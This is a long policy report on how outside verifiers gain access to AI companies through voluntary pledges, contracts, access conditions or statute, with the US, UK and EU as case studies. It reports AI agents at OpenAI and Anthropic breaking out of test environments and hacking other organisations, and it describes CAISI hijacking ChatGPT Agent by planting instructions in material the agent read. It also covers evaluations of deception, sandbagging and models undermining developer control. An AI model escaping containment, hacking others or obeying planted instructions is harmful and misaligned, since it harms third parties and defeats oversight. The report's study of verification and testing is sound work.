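# Voluntary and contractual access to AI companies as a substitute for legal compulsion

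## Consent, contract and legal compulsion as routes into an AI company

Verifying an AI agreement means checking whether a party keeps it, using methods that party does not control. Most of these agreements are still proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international limits on advanced AI. Four of them would ban any training run above a fixed amount of computation, with ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

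To check a ceiling like that, an outsider needs access to the companies that build AI and the companies that run its data centres. A law can require them to give it, enforced by a penalty or a court order. The European Union has a law of this kind, known as compelled access. In the United States, the federal government's review of new models is voluntary, and outsiders get access because the companies agree to it. They may agree in a public promise, in a contract, or in exchange for something they want. How far such consent can replace a law depends first on what a verifier would have to see.

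### What a verifier needs, and who has it

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. This produces the model's weights, a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a verifier would ask for. Companies would declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for, and would submit the weights, the training and usage data and the training code through technology that keeps the contents secret. The verifier would then check that the declarations are correct and complete.

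*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes on-site inspections in which inspectors would confirm that a data centre holds only approved chips, read the chips' activity logs and go through the records of large training runs. Baker and colleagues include staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among their six verification methods. They think both could start with relatively little preparation, whereas the methods that rely on chips and sensors still need a good deal of research. An agreement that restricted research itself would require more access to a company's internal work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI system might screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and pass only signs of a violation to human inspectors.

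Private companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity and produce nearly all notable models. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The research group Epoch AI calculates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training time for several of the largest models.

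Access often requires the consent of more than one company. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A developer can therefore grant access to its code and models, but not necessarily to the data centers where they run.

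### Four routes in, from weakest to strongest

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no contract or statute makes binding. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on safety controls and outside auditing that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

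An access agreement is more definite. The company agrees to let a named outside body examine its models, records or sites. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). How firmly an agreement binds the company depends on its wording.

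An access condition requires a company to admit inspectors or supply information in order to get something it wants, such as a licence, a chip, a grant or a contract. For example, a government could license a sale of AI chips only if the buyer lets inspectors view the data centre by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as relatively established and of medium effectiveness. The buyer can refuse, but then it doesn't get the chips.

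A statute can compel a company to give access without its consent. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it, and the Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access may extend to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may include every level of access that the company's own employees have.

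### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

How reliable access is depends on more than whether it comes through consent, contract or legal compulsion. Two contracts can differ more from each other than a weak contract differs from a promise. Four questions help distinguish these arrangements.

The notice a company must give before ending access matters almost as much as its right to end it, because a company that can withdraw at will can do so on the day it has something to hide. Governments can end access too. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the Trump administration revoked a mandatory Biden-era requirement on 20 January 2025, then set up a similar but voluntary framework on 2 June 2026.

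A company that refuses access sometimes faces no consequence, or only bad publicity. Under the AI Act, the Commission can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Baker and colleagues, drawing on nuclear inspections, mention that the verifier may also presume that a party which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. That presumption makes sense only where the party had a duty to cooperate, because a refusal by a company that never agreed to admit anyone is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

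A contract normally gives rights only to the parties that signed it. Suppose a chip maker and a data centre operator agree on inspections, and a foreign government relies on the results. If the chip maker loses interest in the inspections, that government may have no way to insist on them. Under the AI Act, businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider, but the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

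Voluntary commitments and statutes can both leave gaps. Where the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, and by December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations. But the AI Act exempts research, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubted whether the Act covered such incidents. People familiar with the matter thought it might, on the grounds that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

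### Free entry and binding duties

"Voluntary" can mean that nobody forced the company to sign up, that the company may leave when it likes, or that nobody can make it do what it agreed to while it stays. A bare promise usually has all three properties, which is probably why people confuse them, but an arrangement can easily have some without the others.

A voluntary agreement can create binding obligations, as a lease does for a tenant. Under the AI Act, a company may offer the Commission commitments about its model, and the Commission may make them binding by decision. If the company then breaks them, the Commission can reopen a case it had closed. The company's choice may not be entirely free when the likely alternative is a fine. The nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, also became formal agreements.

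A legal duty can also lack enforcement. The AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission's main powers to enforce them began a year later, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* sets out. Until then, the Commission could not fine providers for ignoring those obligations.

A contract that a company may end on ninety days' notice is a mixed case. A court may hold the company to the terms during those ninety days, and the verifier learns from the notice that something has changed. So a verifier should worry most about exit and enforcement. Voluntary entry causes problems earlier, through adverse selection, because the companies with the least to hide sign up and the others stay away.

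### Testing a model is not the same as verifying an agreement

Much of the access companies grant today is for testing what a particular model can do. Evaluators receive the model, sometimes before release and sometimes with its safeguards removed. Their results are evidence about that model, but an agreement that bans training above a certain size covers every model and every large group of chips, including those nobody has disclosed.

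Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into two parts. The verifier has to establish that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what the company claims and comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether on declared chips or in secret data centres. Testing helps only with the first part, and covers only some of it, because a test of a finished model does not reveal whether the company trained it in the way it claims. Baker and colleagues observe that a verifier could have a perfect set of tests and still be unaware of a hidden model that ought to go through them. They also argue that a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a party that wants to cheat will choose the method with the lowest risk of detection.

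Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view from the hardware side. They write that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, the regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a unit of comparison. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Sales and ownership records help, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million of about 20 million AI chips would still be unaccounted for after further tracing.

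How much this matters depends on the agreement. A site with 10,000 H100s has well under 1% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so it could not keep pace with a leading developer. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model requires, and a cautious agreement would set its ceiling low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Testing every model from all five would therefore reveal nothing about how the rest is used.

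Consent works better for testing a known model than for finding undisclosed ones. A company can hand over one model and keep everything else closed. To show that it has no others, it would have to account for all its chips, and its cloud suppliers would have to account for theirs. Nobody would know to ask the owner of a secret data centre for access. Legal compulsion does not solve this problem by itself. Article 92 is also a power to evaluate a particular model, so a verifier with that power alone could still test only the models it already knew about.

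### The argument over consent

The best argument for consent is that it is faster than legal compulsion. On 1 June 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model that had caused concern in both Washington and Brussels since April. The Commission's legal power to demand such access was still two months away, but Anthropic could see it coming, so it is hard to know how much the agreement owed to consent alone. The American case is clearer. On 2 June President Trump signed an order without waiting for Congress to pass a statute. Newsday (2026) reported that the order lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, and that developers take part voluntarily.

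A company's engineers understand their own systems better than any inspector does, and those who are willing to help will explain things that a legal demand for documents would miss. The AI Act allows for such help by letting the Commission's AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access. Voluntary projects could also test methods that no one has yet used at scale, and Baker and colleagues recommend such pilot programmes.

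Contractual access is even more attractive to an international verifier, which has no legislature or police. To compel a company, the verifier would need a treaty and then a law in each country where the company keeps its chips or staff, whereas a contract needs only the signatures of those who control the access.

Critics of relying on consent first object that companies can withdraw it. In 2023 the companies said they intended to keep their White House commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, but they can change that intention. The government can also prompt changes to agreements. CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

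Independent evaluators who rely on voluntary access report that it is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to test a model, and they have no right to more time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which relays these complaints, found no instrument in its sample that requires independent evaluations or imposes a consequence when they don't happen.

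The last worry is capture. An outside body that depends on a company's goodwill for continued access has a reason not to offend that company, and its checks may become less strict over time. There is little evidence of this in AI so far, partly because the terms of access are often secret. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to President Trump, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which objected to a confidential review process and asked him to release the voluntary framework behind his June order. While the process is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have been lenient.

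## Government testing of AI models by agreement with the companies

Government testing of new AI models is the main example so far of access by consent. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom do most of this testing. Neither began with any power to demand a model, so both have had to rely on what the companies were willing to share.

### From a summit pledge to signed agreements

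In November 2023, the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A group of governments and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The chair's statement recording the plan had no legal force and set no minimum period of access. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

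Companies were slow to follow through. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the British institute test their new models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy each country separately. Two months later, however, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it.

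The first American agreements followed on 29 August 2024. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. The government would get access to major new models before and after their public release. In return, the institute would suggest ways to make the models safer, which it planned to prepare with its British counterpart. The institute, which is part of NIST, became CAISI in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

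Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding. Such memoranda usually record what two sides intend to do without giving either a claim in court. CAISI can also sign firmer agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, it has a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for secure computation between organisations. American law provides this type of contract specifically for federal laboratories and their outside partners. It is not publicly known whether CAISI's current agreements with AI companies take the same form.

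### What the testers did with ChatGPT Agent

In September 2025, OpenAI published an unusually clear account of how this access works in practice. It concerns ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf.

In July 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to the agent. CAISI's staff used this access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. They found two security flaws, which they at first thought were useless because of OpenAI's other protections. Then they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which plants instructions in material that the agent reads. This let them take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

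The British institute examined whether people could get around the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of the models that do not refuse requests, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports. OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement or the training of its filters in response to some of them.

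An outsider who only used the product could not have done most of this. But CAISI found the two flaws when the public was already using the agent, so early access did not keep them out of the release. OpenAI also does not say how many days CAISI had before the release. A one-day repair is an easy test of cooperation, so it is weak evidence that a company would hold back a profitable model for months at a government tester's request.

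### Gemini 2.5 Pro and late access

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it and 15 other companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the British institute only after the release, and said it was keeping its public commitments.

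Google's defence had some basis, because the Seoul commitments ask companies to explain how governments take part in assessing a model's risks, "if at all". A company can comply without giving a government early access, provided it says so. The parliamentarians had a better case about the late safety document, but the commitments are also vague about timing. Google received some bad publicity but no other known penalty. In December 2025 Google DeepMind and the institute announced a closer research partnership.

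Late access is probably a more common danger than outright refusal. Pre-release tests are useful only in the short period between when a model is nearly finished and when the company launches it. A company under commercial pressure can let most of that period pass without refusing access.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with which it has testing agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official description of the agreements' terms. CAISI can evaluate models before public release and continue studying them afterwards. By that date it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

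Developers "frequently", but apparently not always, give testers versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful because an ordinary model will refuse many dangerous requests, and testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret information about subjects such as weapons or cyberattacks. Staff from other parts of government can take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

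NIST has not published the agreements, so outsiders cannot judge how much the companies have promised. They do not know how many days of access a company must give, how much notice it must give before withdrawing, or what CAISI can do if a company provides a model late or not at all. According to NIST, the drafters built in flexibility so that testing could keep up with changes in AI. That is a sensible aim, but flexible terms are also harder for a company to breach.

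### The unpublished White House framework

Less than a month later, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a second arrangement to these agreements. The order told agencies to design secret tests of hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model before giving it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government could choose together. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the assessments to build on CAISI's existing work, and says the government's access comes with requirements on intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

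The government gets at most 30 days of access. The published description sets no minimum, so a company that offered three days would apparently still be taking part. An earlier plan had contemplated 90 days, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Data Privacy and Security Insider relays a report that the White House circulated a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three companies jointly submitted edits.

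The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by the deadline at the start of August. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). As of 10 September, the White House had still not released the text of the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

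By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government has never specified a statutory basis for the framework. In mid-September the government released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government refused to release anything more, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

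The refusal came with an index of the 30 withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, the government tells AI labs which trusted partners may have a covered model before release. The earliest of these is from 25 June, so the government was clearing companies' customers for early access more than a month before it had finished the rules. Officials drew up the lists of partners from confidential customer lists they had received, which means at least some labs were already cooperating, though the government will not name them.

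The government's reasons for secrecy have also shifted. In August, by Protect Democracy's account, a White House official treated the framework as unclassified but declined to "broadcast" it. In October the government argued that releasing the withheld records could do grave damage to national security. Hiding test questions makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on purpose. The same argument seems much weaker for the length of access or the right to withdraw. Protect Democracy says it is asking only for the procedure, the terms and the names of those taking part, not for the secret tests or thresholds.

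### Who CAISI answers to

NIST (2025) told its advisory committee in June 2025 that CAISI would continue to operate within NIST. By October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a news report that they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI.

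In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, two former officials said the White House arrangement was informal. CAISI had no permanent leader. Its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

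Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives.

Neither the critics nor the former officials cite a case of the White House changing a finding. Their concern is that the arrangement makes this possible, and the halt in publication would make such a change harder to notice. Even before the move, CAISI had conflicting jobs, testing the industry's products while serving as its main point of contact in the government. Because five companies supply the models and the White House supervises the staff, few of those involved would be likely to defend an unwelcome result.

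### Leaving, refusing and enforcing

Either side can probably end these arrangements at any time. The form of the 2024 memoranda implies this, and nothing NIST has published about their replacements suggests otherwise. Britain's published 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI deal mostly with the use of AI in the economy and public services, and neither legally binds the company. So a company could stop sending models to either government without breaking a contract, unless the secret American texts are much stricter than their public descriptions.

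Companies that refuse testing face no formal penalty in the United States. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the June order rules out using its terms to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. However, the commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

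On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide within ninety minutes. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used that authority to control access to an AI model. Before the bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, Mythos 5 came back only for trusted partners that the government had picked. The complaint does not suggest that Anthropic had refused a test, but any company considering a refusal now knows that the government has a way to take its best product off the market within hours. Protect Democracy also alleges, with less certainty, that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted.

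American testing may therefore not rest entirely on consent. No law obliges the companies to submit to tests, but they may be agreeing partly because the government has a legal power it could use. That pressure helps a verifier only as long as the government wants the tests, and no one else can replace it. CAISI cannot enforce a non-binding memorandum against a company in court, let alone a foreign government or a member of the public. Protect Democracy's lawsuit is about whether people may read the framework, so it could not make a company follow it.

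The tests leave a great deal uncovered. CAISI examines models that companies give it, and has no known right to inspect data centres, count chips or read the logs of a training run. The White House framework, which is about hacking ability, is narrower still. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code to the public. If so, a model that anyone can download would escape review, even though nobody can recall it after release. Companies that have signed no agreement remain free to decide whether to test their own models.

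### Did the agreements survive, or only the access?

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic outlived the administration that made them, whereas President Trump revoked the mandatory Biden-era rule. Three more companies later signed agreements. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presents the institute's June 2025 renaming as a continuation of its core mission, with support from both parties and from industry.

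The comparison makes the memoranda look a little better than they should, because the mandatory rule rested on an executive order, which a later president can cancel with a signature. A statute would have been much harder to remove. Still, the companies had an obvious chance to leave in 2025 and did not take it.

The counterargument is that the purpose of the testing changed. When Lutnick announced CAISI's new name, he complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed in the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (CIO Dive). CAISI was to concentrate on what he called "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for malign foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards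 and Innovation* (2025). Carvao (2025) reads the change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competitiveness. CAISI then renegotiated the 2024 agreements to match its new instructions.

Some of this is a change of tone, since the 2024 institute also tested for cyber and biological risks and its successor still does. That continuity is what matters to a company's engineers, or to a government that wants to know what the next model can do. A verifier, however, has to measure the same thing in the same way for years, on behalf of parties who do not trust one another. CAISI's agreements lasted because a new administration and the companies could rewrite them together, in private. If another country had relied on them to check an American promise, it would have had no say in the new version and no copy of it.

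A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish CAISI in law, within NIST, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. That would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or absorb it into the White House. Companies could still decline to send it their models unless Congress also required them to send them.

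## Auditors and evaluators the companies choose for themselves

Government testers usually get access to a model and little else. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some private evaluators more, including access to unreleased models, training records and desk space in their offices. This is closer to the access a verifier would need, but the companies chose these evaluators themselves and largely decide what they may see.

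### From testing models to working inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Such tests could not have caught the attack that OpenAI's AI agents made on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company runs its models, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and a tester who has only the model cannot see this.

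Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This included access to the unedited reasoning that the models write before they answer.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, and cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised "employee-like access" that month, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

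### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact some sensitive information. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

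METR took no payment for the main assessment it published that autumn, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It also says that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

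Amodei promised METR ongoing access, but no law requires Anthropic to provide it. Gyges (2026) objected in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, it would probably face only bad publicity, unless their agreement provides for penalties.

### What METR could and could not tell the public

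Access that a company consents to can produce findings it does not welcome. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company had not intended. The three METR reviewers worked under older and weaker terms than those of 15 October. They could use only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could cut any part of their review or veto all of it.

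Anthropic cut nothing from the review. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

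In the spring, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no when summarising a staff survey.

The next assessment had much deeper access and left out much more. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

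METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, so the company's review cannot have delayed it by much more than a week. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

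Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is probably the autumn's most important episode for verification, because an agreement to limit AI development would depend on how companies use their chips.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private accounts had differed. In August it told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section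 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full text. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied that day under the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing trade secrets, but saw no reason why a committee could not read them in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

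### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for its results. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot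 like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It pays for computing, devices and office space, but Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI reads the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce doesn't disclose how long that review may take or who can end the pilot early. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication.

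Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before a model is released. The public will get results about released models, while the unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, but there is no one it can appeal to outside OpenAI and its foundation.

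Apollo's terms give it some protection against censorship. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Several safety researchers told MPR News that this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and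 that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but have not settled the details.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, extends the idea of outside auditing beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the four-point plan that Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, bring in independent evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress. President Trump described the pact as "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

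The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
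| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The listed commitments also leave open what the auditor may examine, who may redact its report, whether anyone will publish it, and what happens if the company dismisses the auditor. The word "hire" suggests that the company pays, but an unpaid six-week pilot might also count, since OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling the accord and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

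Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was a start and would not be the last thing the companies did. Trump praised the developers' self-policing and argued that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. Londono (2026) writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord charts a path towards self-regulation and is in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks the approach is wrong. Duball reports him arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

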